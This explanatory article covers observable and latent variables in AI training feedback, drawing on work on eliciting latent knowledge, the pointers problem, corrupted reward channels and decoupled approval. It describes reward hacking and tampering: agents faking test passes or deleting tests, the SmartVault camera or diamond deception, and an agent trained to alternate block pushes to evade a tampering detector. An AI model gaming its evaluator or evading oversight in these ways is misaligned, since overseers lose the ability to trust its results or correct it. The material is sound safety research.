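# Observable and latent variables in AI training feedback: what feedback can depend on

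## What the split between observable and latent variables is

Developers train many AI systems with feedback. A person or a program judges a system's output, and the judgement changes how the system behaves afterwards. The judge has limited information. A *variable* is any feature that can take different values, such as the temperature outside, the wording of an answer, or whether a program contains a bug. A variable is *observable* if the judge has its value when giving feedback and *latent* if not. Feedback can respond directly to observable variables, but it can respond to latent ones only through their effects on observable ones.

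In each round of training, the system receives an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. An *evaluator* then judges the output. The evaluator may be a person who compares two answers, a program that runs tests, or a second AI model that grades text. The verdict becomes a number, which engineers call a *reward* if higher is better and a *loss* if lower is better. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs like those that scored well more likely. Over many rounds, this changes the system's *policy*, the rule by which it picks an output for each input. The algorithm's only information about whether an answer was right is this number, which the evaluator based on whatever information was available.

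The split matters for oversight because much of what people want from AI systems is latent when they give feedback. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe an engineer who labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect. A failure too subtle for the engineer to detect cannot affect the label. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an evaluator who wants people to be safe and sees footage in which they look safe. The footage may not come from the camera, the camera may point at a moving picture, or the people in view may be actors trained to look happy. If the footage is identical, an evaluator with no other information has to give each of these situations the same score as real safety. Some researchers hold that human values mostly concern latent variables, in which case the problem is not limited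 to unusual examples.

### The weather reporter as a diagram

Researchers state the split exactly by drawing a *causal influence diagram*, which is based on the influence diagram, a tool for modelling decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) cites Howard and Matheson (1984) for the influence diagram. An influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of nodes. *Chance* nodes represent facts about the environment, *decision* nodes represent choices, and *utility* nodes represent the quantity that the choices are meant to maximise. Arrows connect the nodes and never form a loop. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable influences another. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision-maker knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when choosing. A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it.

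The arrows in an ordinary influence diagram need not follow cause and effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) assumes that they do, which is why its diagrams are called causal influence diagrams. The assumption is useful when part of the environment changes, because the arrows then show what else changes with it.

Friedl and colleagues work with a weather reporter. An AI system receives a weather report containing three measurements, M₁ (temperature), M₂ (rainfall) and M₃ (wind speed), together with a question Q, and it gives an answer D. The developers want its best guess about the weather, including weather that no instrument in the report has measured. They can write a simple rule for the reward U:

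U(Q, M, D) = 1 if Q asks for measurement Mᵢ and D equals the value of Mᵢ in the report; otherwise 0.

Asked for the temperature when the report gives 12 degrees, the system earns 1 for "12 degrees" and nothing for any other answer.

Now somebody asks whether the sun was shining. Sunshine, Y, belongs in the diagram, since it influences the readings. The report has no entry for it, though, and the developers have only the same reports that the system has. The arrows of the whole example are these:

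- Y → M₁, M₂, M₃ (sunshine influences the measurements)
- M₁, M₂, M₃, Q → D (the system has the report and the question when it answers)
- M₁, M₂, M₃, Q, D → U (the reward depends on the report, the question and the answer)

There is no arrow from Y to D, so the system has to infer the sunshine from the readings. There is also no arrow from Y to U, so nobody can write a training rule that rewards an answer about sunshine for being true, because nobody who writes or applies the rule knows the true value.

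### The definitions

The observable variables at a decision node are those whose values the decision-maker has as inputs to the decision. Every other variable in the diagram is latent at that node. If Pa(D) is the set of parents of a decision D and **V** is the set of all variables in the diagram, then the observables at D are Pa(D) and the latents are **V** \ Pa(D).

Friedl and colleagues point out that people usually draw such diagrams for the AI system and leave out the developers. But like the AI system, the evaluator makes a decision (what feedback to give) without knowing all the facts. Giving the evaluator a decision node, E, shows this in the diagram. The evaluator's observables are then the parents of E, written Pa(E), and these are the observables that matter for training.

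**O** is the set of variables that the developers observe. A *training objective* is a function U whose arguments all come from **O**. In the weather example, **O** contains the three measurements, the question and the answer, and the rule above uses all five. The answer always belongs to **O** because an evaluator has to see an answer to judge it. Sunshine is not in **O**, so U(Q, M, D) is a permissible objective but U(Y, D) is not. A developer can write down the rule "reward the system if the sun was really shining" but cannot run it.

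The developers choose the objective, a *sampling procedure*, and a *learning algorithm*, which together make up a *training strategy*. The sampling procedure builds the training data, and the learning algorithm takes an initial system and that data and returns a trained system.

The developers can sample data under different conditions. If the temperature readings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, the developers might add reports from hotter countries, where the mean is 20 °C and the standard deviation 4 °C. This change is a *distribution shift*, and it appears in the diagram as a new probability distribution for one or more of the nodes. Each row of the resulting dataset contains the distribution in force, the policy the system followed, the values of the variables in **O**, and the reward, but not sunshine. Better sampling can change which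 situations get feedback, and it may well expose cases where the readings are misleading, but it doesn't add sunshine to the dataset.

### Latent for whom, and when

Whether a variable is latent depends on who is making the decision and when. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as a historical example. The planet is too faint for the naked eye, and astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It was a latent variable for all of them until one night in September 1846, when Johann Gottfried Galle observed it through a Fraunhofer telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. This observation added a parent to Galle's decision node in the diagram but changed nothing about Neptune itself.

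An AI system and its evaluator can also differ in what they observe. If the system receives a data feed that the evaluator never sees, the variables in that feed are observable for the system and latent for the evaluator. "Latent" on its own is therefore ambiguous, and Friedl and colleagues note that in their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues never specify whose latents they mean. However, the difficulties described in that report all arise where the variable is latent for the human developers. This is the sense that matters for feedback, whatever the system can access.

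Two parties can have the same observables but differ in what they can infer from them. Suppose an autonomous drone streams data from its camera and its LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to a human operator. The drone and the operator have the same observables, and the true shapes and distances of nearby objects are latent for both. But the operator can't interpret the raw LiDAR points, while the drone's model may use them to estimate accurately where the walls are. "Observable" therefore means only that a value is available as an input, and an evaluator may be unable to use it.

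Variable names can also be ambiguous. "The wind" can mean the air moving past the station or the figure in the report. Suppose the anemometer jams and shows "no wind" from then on. The figure is still observable, and under the rule above the answer "no wind" still earns the full reward. But if the developers check answers about wind against a second station that works, a system that knows of the fault does better to ignore the jammed instrument and answer from the other readings, or from how windy the place usually is. The system's inputs are the same in both cases, but the evaluator's set of observables is different, and this changes which answer is rewarded.

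Developers can sometimes turn a latent variable into an observable one before they give feedback, as Galle's telescope did when it made Neptune visible. Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to do this for every fact of interest.

### Direct and indirect dependence

The missing arrow from Y to U means that feedback about sunshine can't depend directly on the sunshine. It can still do so indirectly, because the sunshine affects the readings and the readings affect the reward. This indirect path can carry a lot of information.

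Suppose the sun shines on 60 days out of 100, and the weather report shows warm, dry readings on 54 of those days and on 8 of the 40 dull days. An evaluator who has only the report sees warm, dry readings on 62 days. Because 54 of those days (87%) are sunny, the evaluator rewards the answer "sunny" on all 62. Only 6 of the other 38 days are sunny, so on those days the evaluator rewards "not sunny". The feedback therefore rewards the correct answer on 86 days out of 100. "Sunny" earns a reward on 90% of the sunny days and 20% of the dull ones, so the reward is correlated with sunshine even though the evaluator sees only the report.

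But when the report is held fixed, the reward doesn't depend on sunshine. On the 62 warm, dry days, "sunny" gets a reward of 1 whether or not the sun was out. In symbols, the probability that U = 1 given M, Q and D is the same for every value of Y. Sunshine affects the reward only through the readings, so on the 14 days when the readings are misleading, the false answer gets the reward.

The 86% may also not last. Suppose the reporter moves to a warmer country, where 30 of the 40 dull days also give warm, dry readings. The evaluator's guess is still the best available, since 54 of the 84 warm, dry days are sunny, but the feedback is now wrong on 36 days out of 100. An indirect dependence is only as strong as the link between the fact and the measurement, and the environment determines that link. The developers did not write it into the objective, and they may not notice when it weakens.

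### Where the problem comes from

Researchers had described this difficulty as the *informed oversight problem* before anyone drew these diagrams for feedback. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a strong agent B overseeing a weaker agent A, which produces an output y and receives a reward B(y). B cares about some quantity U(y) and wants A to do its best to maximise it. If B's score is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A (roughly, if A can't foresee where the score will err), then maximising the score is equivalent, from A's perspective, to maximising U. But A may have had thoughts while choosing y that B never had, and B's greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem.

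In one example, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and gives B only part of the solution. B wants partial solutions that extend to a complete one. B can solve the puzzle too, but B's solutions mostly don't match A's partial solution, so B can't tell whether it extends to a complete one. In another example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no secret message but can't detect a well-hidden one, so B must give all the cat pictures the same score, whether or not they contain messages.

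A comment on the Arbital page distinguishes the Sudoku example from the cat pictures. The Sudoku solver can justify its fragment by revealing the rest of the solution, and B can easily reward it for doing so. A short proof can show that a cat picture is bad, by revealing the message in it, but no short proof can show that one is good. Asking for supporting evidence therefore helps an evaluator with the puzzle but helps little with the pictures.

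These examples are harder than the weather one because they can also involve limits on computation. Arbital describes a version with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards but infeasible to run backwards. B has the whole output string and wants to know whether it came from an input that begins with 111. The string is enough to determine the answer in principle, but B can't do the computation. Friedl and colleagues set aside such differences in computing ability and assume that every party makes the best possible use of its model of the world. Their diagrams therefore show only what an evaluator can't know for lack of information, but feedback also can't depend on what the evaluator is unable to compute.

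By 2016 the problem was on the agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation. Taylor et al. (2016) list informed oversight and generalizable environmental goals among eight research topics. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, describes work on environmental goals as the search for systems whose goals concern the state of the environment and not their sensory data. This is the same split applied to a system's goals, with sensory data as the observable part and the state of the environment as the latent part.

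Most later work on this split starts from a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center. Its central example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and mechanical devices. The devices are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system does it. A trained predictor takes a camera's observations and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would then show. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good verdict.

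Some of the plans that such a search finds may be far too intricate for a person to follow. One might stop a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or leave a tampered camera that keeps showing the diamond. If these plans lead to the same video, people who judge by the video give them the same score. The location of the diamond is latent for the evaluator and the video is observable, as with the sunshine and the thermometer in the weather example. The diamond case is worse because the system's own actions can change how the video relates to the diamond, whereas a weather reporter has no influence on the thermometer.

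Christiano and colleagues argue that in such a case the predictor in some sense "knows" about the theft. It correctly predicted the camera's output even after the camera had stopped showing the room, which it could hardly have done without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. If the evaluators could ask it whether the diamond was still there and get the answer that its computation supports, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of how to train a system to give such answers.

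The report defines success for developers who start with a model and the method by which they would ordinarily train it. They must produce a modified model that does the same job about as well, in about the same running time, and can also answer questions in natural language. The modified model must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. The report acknowledges that it has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on clear cases. In a clear case, the question is about something definite in the world, the rival answers differ greatly, and some feature of the model's computation tracks the truth and helps the model predict well.

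Friedl and colleagues replace the informal notion with probabilities. Their honest system gives the value that is most probable according to its own model of the world, and they prove that, under their assumptions, feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee such a system. To be this precise, they assume that the developers and the system share one list of variables and that every question refers unambiguously to an item on it. Christiano and colleagues expect trouble with this assumption. A person may think of the diamond's location as a single variable with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what occupies each point in space. The person's variable is then a function of a great many of the predictor's variables, and somebody has to find that function before the question about the diamond has a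 definite meaning for the predictor.

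## Listing the variables and marking which ones the evaluator observes

The list should start from a plain statement of what the designer wants to be true, whether or not anybody can check it. A designer who starts from the available data will tend to leave out variables that nobody has recorded. For a system that writes software, the statement might be "The change does what the user asked for, opens no security hole, and leaves code that other people can work on." Each clause names at least one variable. The designer then adds the causes and effects of those variables, and any record that might contain evidence about them. For the weather reporter, the designer would list sunshine before the thermometer.

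Five questions then help to mark each variable as observable or latent for the evaluator:

1. Does a record of it exist?
2. Does the evaluator have that record when giving feedback?
3. Can the evaluator interpret the record with the time and skill available?
4. Can the system influence the record?
5. What would measuring the variable cost?

A variable is observable if the answers to the first two questions are both yes, and latent otherwise. The third question identifies observables that the evaluator has but can't use. The fourth needs some care, because any useful record of a system's work changes with that work. The concern is whether the system can change the record without changing the fact it records. The fifth matters mostly for latent variables, since it shows which of them the developers could feasibly make observable.

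The Neptune and drone examples show why the questions have to be separate. The answer to the first question changed for Neptune when Galle observed it through his telescope, so a list drawn up the day before would have been out of date. Each list therefore needs a date and a named evaluator. For the drone's LiDAR data, the answer is yes to the first two questions and no to the third, because the operator receives the whole feed but can't read it. Software that turned the points into a picture might fix this without a new sensor.

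### A coding agent rewarded by tests

Suppose a developer trains an agent to modify a large program. The agent receives a request in English, edits files, runs commands, and stops when it reports that the job is done. A grading program then runs two sets of tests, one that the agent can see and run and one that the developer holds back. An engineer has fifteen minutes to look at the results and the files before entering the reward. The evaluator consists of the grading program and the engineer.

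| Variable | Record exists? | Evaluator has it in time? | Evaluator can interpret it? | Agent can influence the record? | Cost of measuring | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the visible tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by editing the tests or writing code that handles only those cases | Seconds of computing | Observable |
| Results of the held-back tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through its code, if it can't reach the test files | Writing and guarding a second set | Observable |
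| Edits to the tests | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, if it can rewrite the version history | Almost nothing | Observable |
| The changed code | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes, the agent writes it | Reading time | Observable |
| Log of commands and their output | Yes | Yes | Barely, at thousands of lines | Yes, through what it runs and prints | Little to keep, much to read | Observable |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes, as text | Yes, the agent writes it | Reading time | Observable |
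| Whether the code does what the user meant | No | No | No record to interpret | It can affect what the user reports | The user's time, perhaps weeks of use | Latent |
| A subtle security flaw | No | No | Only a specialist could find it | It can make the code harder to follow | Days of a specialist's work | Latent |
| Ease of maintenance a year later | Not yet | No | Yes, once it exists | Less, once other people take over | A year's wait | Latent |
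| What the model believes about its own code | No | No | No agreed method | It can choose what it reports | Unknown | Latent |

The held-back results are latent for the agent and observable for the evaluator, which is the reverse of the usual worry. They are useful only while they stay latent for the agent, because an agent that finds the test files can write code for those cases too.

Edits to the tests are easy to forget when listing the variables. They are latent if the developer sends the evaluator only "passed" or "failed", even though the version history contains them and comparing two files is easy. The evaluator then can't distinguish an agent that deletes a failing test from one that fixes the bug.

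Like the LiDAR feed, the log arrives in full and on time, but the engineer can't read it all in fifteen minutes. A second program could search the log for, say, commands that touch the test files. This would give the engineer usable information, but only about things somebody thought to search for.

The security flaw is the oddest entry because it is latent even though the engineer has all the code. The code and the setting in which it runs determine whether the flaw is there, but the engineer isn't told the answer and can't work it out in fifteen minutes of reading. The flaw is latent because the work needed to find it hasn't been done, much like the hidden input in Arbital's one-way function example. The last columns of this row matter most in practice, because a few days of a specialist's time could change the mark from latent to observed.

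People won't find out how easy the code is to maintain until a year after the reward is given. The developers could delay the feedback until then, or ask the engineer for a forecast today. The forecast would be observable, but it would need its own row because the engineer could be wrong.

Written reasoning and belief also need separate rows. The evaluator can read the reasoning, but developers still have to decide whether it should affect the reward. The model's belief may not be a well-defined variable. Friedl and colleagues warn that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs, in which case developers can't reward honesty directly.

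### The pointers problem

"What the user meant" is also hard to measure because a request such as "make checkout easier for returning customers" refers to things in the user's own picture of the world, and the agent's picture may divide things up differently. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that nearly everything people value is likewise defined in terms of their own picture of the world.

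He treats a person as having a causal model of the world with variables X. The person chooses the action a that maximises E[u(X) | do(A = a)], the utility u they expect if they set the action variable A to a. Few of the variables in X are observations. People observe light and infer from it the trees, cars and other people in their models. Utility depends mostly on the true state of these inferred things. For example, people want their friends to be happy, which is different from wanting to think that they are.

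So a person may never learn how well things went by their own standards. One of Wentworth's examples is a customer who pays to have a name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If somebody removes the plaque just before launch, the customer may never find out. For a variable like this, the answer to the second question is no at any date, so waiting doesn't help, although it would with maintenance.

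People can also value things they never think about. If utility is a sum Σ f(Xᵢ) and a decision affects only X₃, the person only needs to compare f(X₃) across the options. A designer who builds the list by asking users what they consider when they choose will therefore miss the other terms.

Wentworth illustrates the danger with an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to worlds where the pictures include news of mass graves. In other worlds the graves exist but the pictures don't show them, so people don't rank those worlds any lower. The AI may then learn that people object to the news reports rather than to the graves.

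All of this could happen even if the person and the AI had the same concepts, and they may not. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as asking which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. "Tree" probably has a counterpart, because it picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, while "ghost" probably doesn't. An AI that uses the person's model inherits its errors, but if the AI uses a more accurate model of its own, that model may contain nothing the person's utility function applies to.

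*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) gives a less exotic case. Many psychologists believe depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other, though people talk about it as if it were one hidden cause. An AI could model all of these phenomena in detail without having a variable for depression. If people then asked it to cure depression, one bad outcome would be that it tries to convince them depression is gone.

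Engineers treat "ease of maintenance" as a single quality, but it may well be a loose cluster of short functions, familiar libraries, clear names and up-to-date notes. When an entry looks like a cluster, the designer can add a row for each part, but should keep the original row because the parts together may leave out something people care about in the whole.

### Objections

A reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the question important but not very new, and compared it to De Blanc's earlier work on "ontological crises", in which an agent's picture of the world changes and its goals no longer fit. The reviewer's main complaint was that the post treats the person's model as fixed, although people learn. The reviewer proposed a rough model with states S₀ and a reward r, loose enough for many detailed worlds to fit it. Each detailed hypothesis has its own states S and a map ι from S to S₀, so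 the reward in state s is r(ι(s)). A person can then be wrong about a great deal while their values still apply. But the rough model never changes, so the scheme helps only where that model was sound to begin with.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader doubted that there is much of a problem for a capable AI, arguing that it will understand English well enough for people to pick out the right variables by describing them in sentences. Wentworth replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise how often he pushes a button. He offers to push it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what he wants and still supply a design with side effects he is unlikely to notice until after he has pushed the button.

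The reader answered that this is a separate "motivation problem". The two problems seem logically separate to me, because finding a variable is a different task from giving a system a goal that depends on it.

The variable "what the user meant" stays latent however well the AI understands the request, because that understanding gives the evaluator no new input.

Another comment in the same thread separates two meanings of "the AI understands what I mean". The AI may know which things in its own model match the things in the person's model, or it may only be very good at predicting how the person will respond to certain words. Evaluators supply reactions, so success in training is mainly evidence of the second kind.

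Demski questions whether translation between the two models is the right aim, since there may be no good translation. He would rather ask whether, in the person's own judgment, the AI's estimates track the truth. This allows the person to trust the AI's estimate above their own, as one might trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. The target has to be agreement with the true value, because if it were agreement with the person's estimate, the AI could do well by fooling the person. This suggests noting beside each latent variable in the list what evidence would persuade the evaluator to trust someone else's estimate of it.

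### How far human and AI concepts match

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the condition under which two agents' latent variables are guaranteed to match. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each latent satisfies *mediation*, which means that once its value is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone.

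Bob's latent must contain whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common. By redundancy, Alice's latent is something they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since both satisfy mediation trivially, so Alice's latent must be a function of each alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close, because it can be estimated from any fair-sized chunk of the gas. The result also holds approximately. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and takes the median, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

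Few entries in the coding table are like temperature. If X₁ and X₂ are two files by the same programmer, coding style might qualify, since either file reveals it. A security flaw in one line of the first file doesn't qualify, because the second file may contain no trace of it. The theorem then gives no guarantee about the flaw, though the AI may still have the concept. The flaw might qualify with different observables, such as two separate attacks that both exploit it.

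In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as an early step, with most of the work still to be done. A commenter there objects that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that this literature has big gaps and connects its mathematics to its examples too loosely.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text develop a human-like organisation of concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared how people and 21 models ground abstract concepts. It sorted their responses into categories and correlated the category frequencies. Models agreed with people far less than people were estimated to agree with each other, and larger models were not reliably closer. The models' overall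 category frequencies were sometimes similar to people's, but the models often applied the categories to different concepts. Both findings can hold, since a model could organise concepts much as people do and still differ on what particular concepts involve.

This matters for the rows that look safest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions catch most misunderstandings. A test suite is a similar kind of exam, and programmers usually write it to catch human mistakes. If an agent makes other kinds of mistakes, passing the tests is weaker evidence that its code is correct than it would be for a human programmer's code.

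The list may also omit variables that nobody knows how to describe. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that machines have some concepts that people lack, and proposes inventing words for them. A designer can't ask the five questions about such a variable until somebody invents a word for it.

### Common mistakes in marking

A variable the AI sees can still be latent for the evaluator, and designers can mistakenly mark it as observable. For example, the coding agent may open a database, notice that half the records are corrupt, and carry on. If neither the grading program nor the engineer receives that information, the corruption is latent for the evaluator, and the reward is the same as if the data were clean. This is why the table's column headings name the evaluator.

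A variable that somebody could measure counts as observable only if the evaluator has the measurement before giving the reward. A specialist could find the security flaw, but unless the specialist reports it by then, the flaw can affect the feedback only through whatever traces the engineer happens to notice. The flaw is therefore marked as latent, and the cost column records that a specialist could find it.

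The easiest mistake to miss is naming a measured proxy after the thing it stands for. For example, a developer marks correctness as observable when the record shows only that certain tests passed. The tests may be too narrow or wrong, which an audit might reveal. A good habit is to name each observable after what the instrument records, such as "all 40 visible tests passed" or "the engineer raised no objection", and to keep "the code is correct" in a separate row marked latent.

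## Writing the feedback rule from observables alone

Once the variables are marked, the designer can write the rule that turns an output into a reward, using only the variables marked observable. If two states of the world differ in value but give the evaluator the same observation, no reward that depends only on the observation can make the system prefer the better state. A reader made this argument, and called it trivial, in an online discussion of theorems by Lang and colleagues about training on feedback from people who see only part of what happens.

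Let s₁ be the better state, s₂ the worse one, and o(s) what the evaluator observes in state s. If o(s₁) = o(s₂), then R(o(s₁)) = R(o(s₂)) for every feedback rule R.

Suppose the coding agent can either repair a bug or write code that recognises the 40 visible tests and returns the expected answers. The evaluator sees only the test results, and both options produce "all 40 visible tests passed", so both get a reward of 1. Now suppose the developers subtract 0.01 from the reward for each minute of computing. The repair takes 30 minutes and the test-recognising code takes 5, so the repair gets 0.70 and the test-recognising code gets 0.95. Doubling the reward for passing doesn't help, because it raises both totals by the same amount. Removing the deduction makes the rewards equal again, and the agent may then settle on whichever option it finds first.

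The argument holds only if the two observations match exactly. Suppose the evaluator rewards passing the held-back tests instead, and real repairs pass them 95% of the time while fakes pass 60% of the time. A repair then earns 0.35 more expected reward than a fake, which outweighs its extra cost of 0.25. Raising the reward for passing would widen the gap. But 60% is an average over the fakes the agent writes today, and training reinforces the ones that pass more often. Once the agent finds fakes that pass more than 70% of the time, faking has the higher net reward again.

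### How much information feedback can carry

Most measurements fall between perfect and useless, and *mutual information* quantifies how informative they are. I(Y; M) is the average amount, in bits, by which learning the measurement M reduces uncertainty about Y. One bit settles a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely.

Hold the question and the system's answer fixed. The reward U is then a function of the measurements M, perhaps with some unrelated randomness added. The *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, gives

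I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; M).

Averaging the measurements, weighting them or passing them through a large reward model can lose information about Y but can't add any. A reward model may have learned a lot about how measurements usually relate to Y, which helps it use them well, but its only evidence about a particular case is the measurements from that case.

For a yes/no fact with even odds, the evaluator starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If a sensor is right 90% of the time, one reading changes the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the answer it shows. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The reading therefore provides about 0.53 bits, and a feedback rule based only on that reading can't give more information about the fact.

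The figure is an average, so it doesn't show which mistakes get rewarded. Suppose half of all programs contain a security flaw, and one scanner gives the right verdict on 90% of flawed programs and 90% of sound ones. A second scanner never raises a false alarm but catches only 73% of flawed programs. Both supply about 0.53 bits, but if the rule rewards programs that raise no alarm, the evaluator will reward 10% of flawed programs with the first scanner and 27% with the second. A designer who worries about undetected flaws should therefore prefer the first.

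The inequality holds the answer fixed. This matters because, if the system has a data feed that the evaluator lacks, its answer may carry information about the fact, perhaps more than all the evaluator's measurements combined. But the evaluator can use the answer as evidence only with some independent reason to think the system answers honestly, and the feedback was supposed to produce that honesty.

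Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use the same inequality to make the stronger claim that an evaluation consisting of K numbers carries at most on the order of K bits about quality, so a single overall score carries very little. The inequality doesn't imply this, since one number with enough decimal places can encode many bits. It is safer to base the limit on the number of distinct scores in use. A whole-number rating from 1 to 10 can carry at most about 3.3 bits, however much the evaluator knows.

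### Corrupted rewards

So far the measurement has been equally reliable everywhere. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that can move to places where its reward signal is wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

Their model extends the *Markov decision process*, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state has a reward. In the extended model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), which the agent receives. The corruption function C_s can differ from state to state. In the shower it turns every true reward into 1, and in a healthy state it changes nothing. The authors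 measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

Without limits on the corruption, no agent is guaranteed to do well. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change before the agent sees it. The agent gets the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. In the robot's case, either the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes could be false, and the observations don't favour either hypothesis.

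The authors then make the task much easier by capping the number of corrupt states, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and making high true rewards common. Even so, they construct worlds in which an ordinary reward maximiser ends up with nearly the worst possible regret. More surprisingly, so does an agent that tries to maximise the *true* reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. In a world with ten risky states, each agent loses 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best on the evidence, but another world produces the same evidence, and there that state is the worst and another is the best. Two corrupt states are enough to make the worlds indistinguishable, so having the right goal doesn't help an agent that has no evidence about which observed rewards to distrust.

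### Decoupled feedback

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check an inflated reading against feedback received in other states. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can also learn a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone how good it is to stand in the shower.

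Everitt and colleagues illustrate the gain with two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. Suppose that in both states the agent receives a report that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. The report must be true, because it could be false only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary learner that sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second can rule out only one of the four possibilities, that the first is worth 1 and the second 0.

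The general theorem allows for q corrupt states. The agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, it can get a report from at least one place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places. In the second case, the correct reports win a majority vote. With three corrupt states, seven places suffice. The authors think careful human evaluations in the laboratory could meet the first condition, and stories about human values, which an agent could hear almost anywhere, could meet the second. Watching a person act is less reliable because it mainly gives evidence about states within easy reach.

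The theorem assumes that an error depends on where the agent is when it gets the report, and that most places are free of errors. These assumptions suit a faulty sensor but not a security flaw that every engineer overlooks, since seven reviews that all miss the flaw will agree on the wrong verdict. The authors note that mistakes by the supervisor call for different assumptions.

They also offer a remedy for agents that can't get extra reports. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. In the easy worlds described above, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The method relies on states with high true reward being much more common than corrupt ones.

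In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned decoupling into a training method for neural networks. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. The learning algorithm uses the score only to adjust the probability of the scored action.

Suppose the supervisor gives "work" a score of 1 and "press the button" a score of 0, and pressing the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent then receives. Ordinary training gives the agent 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. With decoupling, if the agent presses the button, a query about working returns 11 and a query about pressing returns 10. If it works, the queries return 1 and 0. In both cases, "work" scores one point higher. The paper proves that such a bonus cancels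 out of the average update if it doesn't depend on the query.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. Feedback is stored as the distance between pairs of movable blocks, so an agent can change its score by pushing a block. The supervisor's scores were not designed to penalise this. The table shows results from one task for comparison agents and for agents trained by policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly.

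| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that agents disturb the blocks at a rate of about 6% even without any incentive to do so. Approval alone produced much of the improvement, since agents trained this way consider only the score for the current action and don't seek later opportunities to tamper. With a second learning algorithm, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Each result is an average of only two training runs, but the gap from standard training is very large.

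The detector row shows that an agent can learn to evade a penalty added to a rule. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

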